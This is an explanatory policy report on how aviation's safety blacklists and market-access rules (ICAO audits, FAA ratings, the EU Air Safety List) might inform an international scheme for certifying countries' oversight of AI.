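# Blacklists and market-access conditions for countries with weak oversight: what aviation's approach offers AI governance

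## How does aviation keep out airlines from poorly supervised countries?

Countries use blacklists and market-access conditions to turn away foreign firms that they believe nobody is supervising properly. A blacklist is a public list of countries or firms that a government refuses to admit or deal with. A market-access condition is a requirement that a product or firm must meet before entering a market. Civil aviation has used both for decades. Governments now face a comparable problem with artificial intelligence (AI), because people use AI systems that companies in other countries have built under those countries' rules or under none.

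A jurisdiction is a state or bloc with its own laws and regulators, such as Japan or the European Union (EU). Oversight is the regulators' work of licensing, inspecting and correcting firms. A jurisdiction is weak if its rules or its enforcement of them falls below an agreed minimum, regardless of its wealth or power. For example, a rich country with no rules on a dangerous product counts as weak.

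### The bargain in the Chicago Convention

An airliner may visit three countries in a day, and no country has the resources to inspect every foreign aircraft, pilot and maintenance shop itself. The Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments negotiated in Chicago in 1944, therefore makes each state answerable for the aircraft on its register and the airlines it licenses. Article 33 requires each member to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences of every other member, provided that the requirements behind them are "equal or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention. South Africa quoted the article in *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper for the Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. An annex to the Convention applies the same rule to the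 certificate under which an airline operates.

The rest of the system depends on that proviso. A state has to recognize another state's certificates only if they are based on the minimum standards. In practice, states that invoke the proviso look at whether the other state enforces those standards as well as whether its laws include them.

Two further provisions let a country keep out airlines when it doubts their home country's oversight. Article 6 bars airlines from running scheduled international services into a country without that country's permission. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its own scheme on this article and on the air transport agreements that the United States signs with its partners, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. The model agreement lets either side ask for talks about the other's safety standards, and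 suspend or limit the other's airlines if the other side does not correct the problems within a reasonable time. Either side may act before holding talks if waiting would be dangerous.

### ICAO's audits

The Convention does not specify who decides whether a country meets the standards, but ICAO partly fills this role. Since 1999 its auditors, some seconded from member states, have examined national aviation authorities under the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. According to ICAO, the programme had reached 187 states by January 2025, which together oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic.

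The auditors assess a state's regulator rather than its airlines. They look for eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system. Five concern what the state has set up: a basic aviation law, detailed operating regulations, an authority to apply them, qualified staff, and technical guidance for that staff. The other three concern what the state does: issuing licences and certificates, monitoring the holders, and making sure the faults it finds are fixed. For each element, the auditors work through standard "protocol questions". The state's score, called "effective implementation", is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

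That is the world average for 2025, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* on ICAO's news site, Uniting Aviation. The formula gives every question equal weight, so a state can raise its score by passing laws and writing manuals without improving its daily work, which is the hardest part. The three greatest weaknesses that ICAO found worldwide were in resolving known safety problems, carrying out inspections, and having enough qualified staff.

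Audit scores also become outdated. Peytchev, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *USOAP Insight*, counted only 20 audit activities in 2025, which produced 2,862 findings, while states closed 985. In the same newsletter, a senior ICAO official said the organisation needed to explore time limits for old audit results.

ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means that a state is letting the holder of a licence or approval keep using it despite not meeting the minimum requirements, and that this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. Zimbabwe had such a concern over its air navigation services until August 2026, according to ATCNews' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026). When ICAO raises a concern, it gives the technical details to the state in question and all other members,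 and each of them decides what to do. ICAO itself does not ground anyone. It also publishes every state's score, so insurers and passengers can see a poor result as well as governments.

### The American country ratings

Since 1992, the United States has made its own judgments about whether foreign regulators are competent. An assessment usually begins when a foreign airline applies to the US Department of Transportation for a permit and the department asks the FAA about the airline's home regulator. The FAA sends a small team, including flight operations and maintenance inspectors and an aviation lawyer, to spend about a week at the regulator with a checklist arranged by ICAO's eight elements. It may also use other reliable information, either alongside a visit or instead of one. If the first results are bad, the two sides hold "final discussions", in which the regulator can show how it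 will correct the faults.

Each assessment gives a country one of two ratings. Category 1 means that the country meets ICAO's standards on all eight elements, and Category 2 means that it fails on at least one. The first assessments found two-thirds of the regulators deficient, according to a later notice on changes to the scheme, the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024).

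Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States may continue at their current level, with closer FAA surveillance, but others may not start. The rating also bars new "codeshares", in which a US airline sells seats under its own flight number on the foreign airline's aircraft. The FAA's *OpSpec A008, IASA Category 2 Operational Restrictions, Operational Control, Aeronautical Weather* (2025), an instruction to FAA inspectors, fixes the airline's routes and frequencies and generally forbids it to add or swap aircraft. The only way around these limits is to "wet-lease", or hire an aircraft with its crew, from a properly supervised carrier, either American or from a Category 1 country.

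Few countries are in Category 2 at any time. The FAA's April 2025 list, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), put Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the six small island states that share the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority in Category 2. It was still the latest published list in November 2026, as EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026) noted ahead of a reported new FAA review of India. Large countries can also be placed in Category 2, as India was from January 2014 until 2015. The FAA rates only countries whose airlines serve or want to serve the American market, and it drops those that have gone inactive, so absence from the list is weak evidence about a country's oversight.

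### The EU Air Safety List

The EU goes further than a freeze. Since 2006, under Regulation 2111/2005, the European Commission has published a list of airlines that may not fly to, from or over EU territory. A committee of aviation experts from the member states, supported by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), advises on the list and normally meets two or three times a year. Annex A lists airlines under a full ban, and Annex B lists those that may fly only under conditions. If a country's regulator cannot do its job, the Commission can ban every airline that regulator has certified, including airlines whose names the Commission does not know. Here too, a banned airline may wet-lease aircraft from an airline in good standing.

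The evidence comes from member states, EASA, foreign governments, international bodies and, in serious cases, a visit. In February 2025, for example, a European team spent five days at Suriname's aviation authority and sampled three of the country's airlines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1144* (2025) records that Suriname had not amended its aviation act since 2002, so inspectors still lacked the power to enter facilities and see documents, a fault that ICAO had pointed out in 2009. The authority had no money for refresher training. Its inspectors closed findings without asking what had caused them, and the same serious faults came back. Before any ban, the airlines concerned may see the file, comment in writing and speak to the committee.

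The EU's list held 154 banned airlines after the June 2026 update, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose regulators the Commission considers inadequate, 22 were Russian, which the Commission counts separately, and six were single airlines from elsewhere. Two more, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, could fly to the EU only with certain aircraft types. In December 2024 the list had 129 banned airlines, 100 of them from 15 such countries, according to the European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024). By June 2026, Suriname and Tanzania had come under a general ban, and Kyrgyzstan's had been lifted after almost twenty years.

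### Permission for each airline

Under a 2014 regulation, even a foreign airline that is not on the list needs an authorisation from EASA to fly passengers or cargo commercially to the EU, regardless of its home regulator's standing. EASA assesses the airline itself, first when it applies and then continuously. Pakistan International Airlines lost its authorisation in 2020 and regained it only in late 2024.

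National inspectors also carry out ramp inspections, in which they board a foreign aircraft at a European airport and check its condition, documents and crew licences. EASA pools the results and passes its analysis to the Commission and the committee, so a run of bad inspections can count against an airline when they next review the list. The Commission steers inspections towards aircraft from countries that worry it. In June 2025 it asked member states to prioritise aircraft from Armenia, Iraq, Kyrgyzstan and Libya.

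### Judging a country and judging a firm

ICAO's audits and the FAA's categories apply to countries, EASA's authorisations apply to firms, and the EU list applies to both. In the June 2026 update, the EU removed all airlines from Kyrgyzstan from its list because the country's oversight had improved, and added a single Algerian carrier, Air Express Algeria, because of its own shortcomings (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026).

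Jurisdictional certification means approving a country's whole system of oversight instead of each firm or product. It saves effort, because one week at a regulator can settle the position of dozens of airlines. It also tests the oversight that keeps those airlines safe between inspections. A check on a single airline shows only its condition at the time, so someone in its home country has to notice if standards slip the next month.

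Good airlines in badly supervised countries lose a market through no fault of their own. The EU exempts some of them. Delpero (2026), in *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?*, lists Angola among the 16 countries under a general ban, "except for two" airlines. A country rating can also miss an unsafe airline under a sound regulator, and only a check on the airline itself will find it.

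A ban on one airline can also widen to cover its whole country. Suriname's Blue Wing Airlines had been on the EU list since 2010, and Air Tanzania was added in December 2024. In both cases, the EU later extended the ban to every airline from that country. Two Iraqi airlines are on the list, but the Commission has so far left the country's other carriers off, even though it has found serious weaknesses in Iraq's regulator.

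Careful authorities also do not always agree about a country, even when they measure against the same ICAO standards, as the FAA and the EU do. Suriname was in the FAA's Category 1 in April 2025, two months after the European visit. The FAA's rating may have rested on an older assessment. Either way, a government that relied on that rating would have admitted airlines that the EU was about to ban.

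### How AI reaches its users

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run models) can run the model. The provider, the firm that develops a model or system and puts it on a market under its own name, is roughly equivalent to the airline in aviation. Some models do one job, such as reading X-rays, while general-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task and serve as components in many products. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models as a class.

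Most people use AI as a hosted service, such as ChatGPT. The model's weights stay on a server, often in another country, and users reach the model over the internet, either through an app or through other software that connects to it by a programming interface. The provider can monitor how people use the service, change it overnight or cut a customer off.

The provider of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them without further contact with the provider. The provider cannot recall the copies. The Chinese firm DeepSeek has released such models.

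A model can also arrive inside a product, such as a car, a medical device or a program that sorts job applications. The product's maker may have trained the model, downloaded it, or connected the product to another company's hosted service, and the buyer often can't tell which. A product from a well-supervised country may therefore run on a model from a poorly supervised one.

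## Did the aviation lists work, and what did they depend on?

Downgrades and bans have cost airlines and tourist industries money, and several countries have rebuilt their aviation regulators to escape them. The evidence that these measures made flying safer is much weaker, partly because the countries that reformed were usually under several pressures at once and often had foreign help.

### Traffic and tourism

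*The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) gives the broadest estimate of how an American downgrade affects traffic. It uses air passenger numbers from 1994 to 2018 for six countries that the FAA had downgraded (Ghana, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines and Thailand) and twelve others. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the downgraded countries with the change in the others over the same years, so that worldwide booms and slumps cancel out. After adjusting for GDP, prices and exchange rates, the paper finds that a downgrade cut passenger numbers by 22.7 per cent.

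That figure is shaky. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and its standard error allows anything from a fall of about 42 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent. The published equation has no term for lasting differences between countries, so the estimate may partly reflect which countries already had small airline industries. The estimate also counts the Philippines as restored in March 2011, although a Philippine tourism official was still playing down the country's Category 2 rating in 2012, according to The Peninsula.

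The size of the drop is also puzzling, because a downgrade freezes only flights to the United States. A drop of more than a fifth in all traffic would have to come largely from damaged reputation or from other countries' reactions. The EU banned Indonesian and Philippine airlines during part of the same period, and the study does not separate the effects of the bans from those of the downgrades.

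Manuela and de Vera (2015), in *The impact of government failure on tourism in the Philippines*, did try to separate them. The FAA downgraded the Philippines in January 2008 and the EU banned its airlines in April 2010. The study used monthly data to estimate three linked equations, for tourist spending, arrivals and length of stay, and adjusted for economic growth in rich countries and for the exchange rate. The downgrade reduced tourism receipts by $28.28 million a month in the year after it was imposed, or roughly $340 million in total. The ban reduced them by $13.68 million a month in the year after it began, or roughly $164 million. The year after the downgrade was also the year of the global financial crisis, and a single growth variable may not capture all of the crisis's effect on tourism.

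Visitors kept coming, but they stayed for less time and spent less. In 2012 the tourism official could truthfully say that arrivals had grown by more than 11 per cent the year before. Foreign airlines could still bring people in, and many of the visitors were Filipinos with foreign passports who would have visited their families anyway.

A ban can harm a country far beyond the routes it closes. No Philippine airline had flown to the EU since 1999, so the ban stopped no flights there, but it hurt tourism through insurers. The Independent reported that European insurers warned tour operators about packages that included flights between the islands, and operators in Germany, Britain and France cancelled bookings.

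### Oversight and accidents

The main official study of the EU list is the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019). It drew on 44 interviews and 103 valid survey responses, and reported a consensus that the list had improved safety standards abroad. However, 71 of the 103 responses came from EU institutions or member states' authorities, and only 15 from aviation authorities outside the EU. The evaluators chose Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia as case studies because all three had come off the list, so the cases can't show how often bans succeed. In Kazakhstan, officials said, plausibly, that the ban had kept air safety on the political agenda for years, until the reforms were deep enough for the EU to lift it.

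The evaluation's main quantitative evidence is a ramp-inspection ratio that rises with the faults European inspectors find on foreign aircraft. The worldwide average fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.85 in 2009 and 0.65 in early 2018, so about four-fifths of the improvement came in the first three years. Some of the improvement would have happened even if no airline had changed its practices, because banned airlines no longer land at EU airports and their bad results mostly drop out of the average.

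Most of the evidence on ICAO audit scores compares a single country's scores before and after it was listed. The EU banned all of Indonesia's airlines in 2007, let seven of them back over the following years and cleared the rest in June 2018. According to Airport Technology, ICAO raised Indonesia from 151st to 55th in its safety ranking in November 2017, with a compliance score of 81.15 per cent. But the FAA had also downgraded Indonesia from April 2007 to August 2016, and ICAO's own auditors had pressed it to improve throughout, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to the EU ban. A better test would compare listed countries' scores with those of equally weak countries that stayed off the list.

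EU technical assistance also makes it harder to tell how much the ban itself achieved. EASA sends experts to countries that are on the list or close to it, and the Commission credits this help with getting several of them off. The ban may have made governments willing to take advice they would otherwise have ignored, or the advice itself may have caused most of the improvement.

The list probably also changes behaviour before the Commission bans anyone. Only a limited fraction of the Commission's investigations ended in a ban, and in some others the home authority restricted the airline or withdrew its certificate first. This early effect may be the list's largest, but it is hard to measure because the Commission keeps its early warnings confidential.

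The evaluators planned to track crashes involving EU passengers, but the evaluation reports no measured effect of the list on these crashes. Any effect would be hard to detect because fatal crashes are so rare. The whole world had ten fatal airliner accidents in 2017, none involving a passenger jet, so one country's record can look better or worse for years by luck alone.

### Mexico's downgrade

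On 25 May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 after finding at least 28 deficiencies. According to Aviation Metric, the FAA said that Mexico's laws or regulations were inadequate for overseeing its airlines to minimum international standards. The FAA had downgraded Mexico once before, from July to December 2010.

Mexican airlines were already flying less because of the pandemic when the usual freeze on new flights to the United States took effect, and the freeze kept them at that low level as demand returned.

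Mexican airlines had lost $460 million and 2.3 million passengers to the downgrade by August 2022, according to a report by a Mexican tourism council and a university research centre, summarised in Aviación al Día's *Mexican airlines lost US$460 million* (2022). Aviacionline's *Mexico’s airlines lost over one billion dollars due to safety downgrade* (2023) reported that industry sources put the loss above $1 billion by June 2023. If both figures are right, losses rose from about $31 million a month in the first fifteen months to about $54 million a month afterwards. This could be because the market was recovering or, equally, because the two sources counted losses differently.

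All such figures depend on a guess about how many passengers the airlines would otherwise have carried, and they come from an industry that wanted its rating back. *Mexico's Category 2 Safety Rating Continues to Harm Aviation* (Hanna, 2022) gives an even larger figure of $9.32 billion, or 65 per cent of the airlines' revenue. That is very hard to reconcile with a measure that let every existing flight continue.

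American airlines clearly benefited, since they could add flights to Mexico while their Mexican competitors could not. However, the limits on codeshares hurt American airlines with Mexican partners.

Mexico amended its civil aviation law in 2023, and American specialists helped its regulator address the findings. The FAA restored Category 1 that September, after nearly 28 months. The freeze gave Mexico a strong reason to act. But Mexico had already been downgraded and restored in 2010, so a downgrade can get specific faults fixed without ensuring that the regulator stays sound.

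### Countries that stayed on the list

Some countries took far longer than Mexico. The European Commission acknowledged in 2019 that several countries on the original 2006 list were still on it because the ban had not led to ambitious reform. Kyrgyzstan stayed on the list for twenty years. AirlineRatings' *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means* notes that all of Nepal's airlines have been banned since 2013, regardless of their individual safety records.

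A ban puts little pressure on a country whose airlines have little business to lose in Europe. Kyrgyzstan's flagship carrier, Asman, is only two years old and started as a regional airline because of the ban, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kyrgyz airlines welcomed back to EU skies* (2026). The reward for reform was therefore small. It was also some way off, because leaving the list does not by itself produce flights. Each airline still needs suitable aircraft and its own EU approval, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026).

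To help get the EU ban lifted, the Kyrgyz authority first suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving only seven in the country, as ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reported. Few governments want to close two-fifths of an industry, especially when the owners are local and the benefits go to whoever can later afford to fly to Europe.

A national ban also weakens each airline's incentive to invest in safety, because a Nepalese carrier that spends heavily on it will usually stay banned until its government fixes the regulator.

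Lack of money is another explanation. Some people from affected countries told the Commission's evaluators that a ban could leave an airline unable to pay for the improvements it needed, because insurance becomes more expensive and loans harder to get. Ahmad (2009), in *Adapting the Existing Regime for the Contemporary World*, went further and argued that blacklisting permanently disables the aviation of financially and technically weak countries. "Permanently" is too strong, since Mozambique and Zambia are poor and both got off the list. Their cases suggest that a poor country can reform if it has help and a reason to, although we can learn little from them about countries that had neither.

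### Seven conditions for a list to work

These cases point to seven conditions.

1. Governments agree on a minimum standard. Countries accepted ICAO's standards when they joined the Chicago Convention, so the Commission can say that it demands nothing beyond rules they already have a duty to follow.

2. Outsiders can check the oversight. Without audits, visits and ramp inspections, a listing would rest on reputation or politics.

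3. Each product can be traced to one responsible state. Every airline holds its certificate from a particular authority. Some banned airlines tried to escape by moving their aircraft, managers and staff to another country and starting again as a new company. The Commission investigated the successors and took further action where it saw the need.

4. There is a gate where entry can be refused. An airliner has to cross a border that controllers watch and land at an airport. In 2018 Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, introduced a system that alerts controllers when an aircraft without authorisation tries to enter. The gate also has to cover the whole market. Before the EU had a common list, one airline that some member states had banned simply flew to the nearest airports in neighbouring states and took its passengers on by bus.

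5. The market is worth more than the cost of reform. Mexico's airlines had a great deal to lose in the United States, while Kyrgyzstan's had almost nothing to lose in Europe.

6. The danger stays out when the entrant does. An airliner that may not enter EU airspace cannot crash there. Europeans do still board banned airlines on trips abroad, and the EU tries to cover this gap by making ticket sellers name the airline that will operate each flight. Passengers can refuse to travel on a banned one and get their money back, though some of those the evaluators consulted thought that few people knew about the list.

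7. There is a known way off the list. In the scheme's first three years, European experts visited more than ten countries, and an airline could expect removal once they had verified full compliance, according to the European Commission (2009). Some people consulted for the later evaluation complained that banned airlines got too little guidance on how to solve their problems.

A list can be of some use without all seven. The ban on Nepal's airlines has kept them out of European airspace since 2013, though it has not yet brought the reforms the EU wants. That kind of protection depends mostly on control over market access and containment of the danger. Getting another country to change depends much more on the value of the market and the way off the list. The list is also cheap for the EU to run. Its committee cost about €2 million over ten years, so the Commission can maintain a ban for decades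 while it waits for reforms.

### When reform pays

The incentive in the fifth condition can be written as a formula. Reform pays when

p × R > C

where p is the chance of being listed without reform, R is the revenue at stake in the listing market, and C is the cost of reform, with R and C covering the same number of years. For a country already on the list, p is 100 per cent, and R is the revenue it could win back.

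The numbers in the following examples are invented, and each number covers five years. For the AI provider, "reform" means meeting the listing market's standard, for example through more testing, better security and later releases.

| Invented case | Chance of listing (p) | Revenue at stake (R) | p × R | Cost of reform (C) | Does reform pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State whose airlines fly many routes to the listing market | 50% | $400 million | $200 million | $60 million | Yes |
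| State already listed, whose airlines would fly few such routes | 100% | $20 million | $20 million | $60 million | No |
| AI provider that earns little in the listing market | 50% | $5 million | $2.5 million | $40 million | No |

In the first case, reform would still pay if the chance of listing were above 15 per cent. In the third, it would not pay even if listing were certain, because reform would cost the provider $40 million and protect only $5 million in earnings. Stricter inspectors could not change that. At a 50 per cent chance of listing, the provider would need to earn more than $80 million in that market for reform to pay.

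The formula simplifies in several ways. Profit would be a better measure than revenue, since an airline that loses a route also saves on fuel and wages. R should include indirect losses, such as the cancelled Philippine holidays. The European Commission also found that some other countries unofficially copy the EU list, which adds to the losses of listed countries. Reform may also bring benefits at home, such as fewer crashes on domestic flights, which should be subtracted from C.

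It also treats the country as a single decision-maker, but the airlines lose the revenue while the government has to pass the laws and pay the inspectors. This may partly explain why Mexico let its rating fall twice when the American market was worth so much to its airlines. A country also can't carry out a reform that would pay for itself over five years if it can't raise the money in the first year.

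The countries that run the lists can change these sums by giving technical assistance, which lowers C for the country that receives it, or by acting together, which raises R. If ten markets like the one in the third case adopted a common list, the invented AI provider would have $50 million at stake instead of $5 million, and reform would pay once the chance of listing rose above 80 per cent.

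## What would an aviation-style scheme for AI look like?

The most detailed plan for applying aviation's approach to AI is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by academics and policy researchers. The paper proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies. Participating countries would refuse AI products from anywhere that lacked a certificate. The proposal takes three existing bodies as models: ICAO; the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency; and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

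The plan covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. It focuses on "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. The authors expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector, where most of the leading work was happening. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with an estimated $3 billion from the US government. The authors also thought military arms control would take too long to make civilian rules wait for it.

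### Certifying a country

Governments with leading AI industries would start by setting up their own regulators and helping other countries build similar ones. A group of like-minded states would then found the IAIO, which would work with national regulators on minimum standards for AI firms, data centres and the regulators themselves. Each country could choose how to meet the standards through its own laws. The IAIO would advise weaker regulators and inspect firms for states that asked it to.

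To certify a country, the IAIO would check that the country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. On enforcement, the proposal cites FATF, which assesses eleven practical outcomes as well as the text of the law. Assessing outcomes would avoid a weakness of ICAO's score, in which a written manual can count for as much as a working inspection. But outcomes are hard to judge in AI, because a country where no model has caused a disaster may have good inspectors or may just have been lucky.

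Certification would also reverse aviation's default. Members of the Chicago Convention accept each other's certificates unless they have reason to doubt them, and the EU's list names the failures. The IAIO would instead name the countries that pass, so unassessed countries would lose access along with those that had failed.

### What the standards might require

As an illustration, the proposal sketched three kinds of licence:

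- **Models.** A company would need a licence to develop or release any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. It would have to tell its regulator in advance what data, training method and hardware it planned to use, and the company or an outside tester would assess the risks.
- **Firms.** Any company that trained models with more than a set amount of compute would need a licence that depended on its security and its past compliance.
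- **Data centres.** Any data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need a licence. Its operator would have to turn away unlicensed customers, account for every chip it bought and report anyone training a frontier model.

The two numbers fitted together in 2023. If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for the best chips of the time, then 1,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁷, and the time they need to reach the model threshold is

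10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. A data centre too small to need a licence would therefore have taken more than a month to train a model that did.

Both numbers are now out of date. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released five months before the proposal, took about 20 times the threshold amount of compute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that legislators have since set much higher thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", while California and South Korea use 10²⁶, a hundred times the 2023 figure. The 1,000 chips in the example would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶. Data centres have also grown. The company xAI opened one in 2024 with about 100,000 chips.

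Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the model threshold, but whether to raise or lower it isn't obvious. Raising it keeps the focus on the few leading developers. But training methods keep improving, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations today can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If the aim is to license every model above a given level of danger, the threshold should fall over time.

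### Import and export bans

Certification would matter because participating states would allow the import or sale of relevant AI products only if every country in their supply chains was certified. In one version of the rule, any AI that helped to develop a product would also have to come from a certified country. A car made in Germany could then be barred because its engineers had used an uncertified country's model to write the braking software. Aviation bans are much narrower, since they don't extend to goods that a banned airline has carried. An appendix to the proposal argues that world trade law would permit such restrictions.

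Participating states could also refuse to export AI chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. A certificate would not guarantee a sale, because governments could still refuse for other reasons. Groups of states already coordinate export controls on missile, nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Members tell each other about sensitive exports and follow a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer refused by one member from getting the same goods from another.

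These export limits would affect countries that an import ban would do little to hurt. Kyrgyzstan's airlines had little business to lose in Europe, and a country that sells no AI abroad similarly loses nothing when others refuse to buy its AI. Such a country may still badly need foreign chips.

### Making members enforce the bans

The proposal's most original feature is an optional rule that a country must write these bans into its own law, after some lead time, to be certified. ICAO has no equivalent because it leaves each member to decide how to respond to its findings.

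The rule is meant to solve a free-rider problem. When a country breaks an international agreement, all the other members benefit if somebody punishes it, but whoever does so loses trade and strains its relations with that country. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the job to the others. Under the proposed rule, a member that kept buying uncertified AI would lose its own certificate and, with it, access to the other members' markets. Once the laws were in place, the bans would apply automatically, and countries would need to organise only if they wanted to stop enforcing them.

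This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the IAIO's board would still have to decertify a large member that stopped enforcing the bans. The states on that board would face much the same temptation to overlook the failure.

The authors also admit that the departure of one key market could start a chain of exits. They don't explain how, but an invented example shows how it could happen. Countries A, B, C and D buy 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of AI products a year. Certified members trade only with each other, and outsiders trade freely among themselves. The table shows how large a foreign market C and D could sell to if they stayed certified or left.

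| Situation | C stays | C leaves | D stays | D leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four are certified | 80 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| A has left | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| A and C have left | – | – | 30 | 60 |

While all four are certified, none gains by leaving. Once A leaves, C can sell just as much outside as inside, so the cost of enforcing the bans is enough to make it leave too. D's market is then twice as large outside as inside, so it follows, leaving B alone. If members banned only imports, they could still sell to A, and the main reason to follow it out would be to keep buying its AI. That could be enough if A made the best models.

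Under a weaker version, members would only be asked to adopt the bans. The authors think this would take less political will to launch, and that the stronger version might be weakened to this one after a major member left, if the agreement survived at all. They say mandatory enforcement has worked well in some parts of shipping regulation.

### Do agreements tied to trade work better?

Trager and colleagues support the use of trade measures by citing a 2022 study as evidence that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. The study was led by Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada. His team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 gave enough detail to pool their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with the co-author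 Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, groups treaties into six areas: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction. In the other five areas, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

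The study supports the proposal less than its authors suggest. Its "trade and finance" category is based on a treaty's subject, and governments may keep to a tariff agreement largely because they want the lower tariffs. An AI safety agreement backed by import bans would be about safety, so it would probably belong with the security treaties, which showed no measurable effect. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with non-members but is an environmental treaty.

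Trager and colleagues also write that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance laws are the most likely to succeed, but this claim merges two separate findings. Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms, so enforcement doesn't explain their success.

The result for the other five areas is more relevant. It suggests that a safety agreement needs penalties and that audits alone achieve little, which fits the proposal's emphasis on market access. The study also found that treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to do better, which is a reason to start with a small group.

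Some of the findings count against the proposal. Maritime treaties showed no measurable effect, although shipping is one of the proposal's three models. According to Hoffman's own summary, Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the effects of treaties were also much smaller when measured from ratification and absent when measured from entry into force. This is a problem for a scheme whose pressure is supposed to build over years of audits. However, a treaty with no measured effect may be one that nobody has studied well. The IAIO might not need a treaty either, since national import laws could achieve most of what a treaty would.

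The proposal's other evidence is that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year of the Chicago Convention, and 23 in 2019, even though traffic had grown enormously. Jet engines, radar and better navigation arrived in between, so the comparison can't show how much ICAO contributed.

### Tracing the AI in a product

The import ban depends on knowing which AI went into a product. Trager and colleagues compare this to timber certification. A plank from a well-managed forest looks like any other, so the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable wood, has auditors follow the wood from one certified company to the next. Trager and colleagues note that methods exist for marking who owns a digital file and showing that nobody has altered it. They also suggest that regulators could check that a company trained a model on the hardware it declared.

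These methods might establish where a model came from, but they wouldn't show who had used it. If an engineer asks a chatbot for code and pastes it into a car's software, the code may carry no trace of the model. A regulator would have to rely on the manufacturer's records and punish false declarations. This could work for a large carmaker with a compliance department, but much less well for thousands of small software suppliers, some of which may not know which models their contractors used.

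A narrower ban would be easier to enforce. It could cover models and hosted services that providers sell directly, along with products that contain a model, but exclude products merely designed with AI's help. However, it would also reduce the penalty for staying uncertified.

### Secrets and inspections

Inspecting a frontier developer properly may require access to its algorithms, data techniques and training settings. The IAIO's staff could leak this information, or hackers could steal it from the organisation. The proposal therefore leaves inspections of firms to their home regulators, which would act as a "firewall" between the developers and the international body.

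The standards themselves could still reveal secrets. Suppose an American company discovers a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute. The IAIO would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁴ operations to 10²³ to keep covering the same models, and every rival would infer from the change that somebody had made a breakthrough. The paper responds that regulators could estimate efficiency from a model's compute and test results without learning the method. Rivals would still learn from the lower threshold that such a method exists.

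Trager and colleagues also suggest borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began using national intelligence after its inspectors had missed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The IAEA restricted the material to a few staff, made them sign non-disclosure agreements and let governments brief its director general privately. A state could also recommend an AI standard to the IAIO without explaining why it was needed, although other states would then have less reason to adopt it. They accept that such procedures probably won't solve the problem completely.

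The firewall also makes certification less reliable. The European experts who visited Suriname could check a sample of its airlines as well as question its regulator. The IAIO's assessors would usually have no access to the leading AI developers, so they would judge a regulator largely on its own account of its work.

### Rival powers

The great powers have similar interests in safe aviation and in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The authors concede that these powers' interests in AI diverge more, and that some states might use monitoring to learn about rival companies. They suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for states with advanced nuclear technology. They also argue that even rival states want to avoid global catastrophes and to stop small groups from using AI to threaten them.

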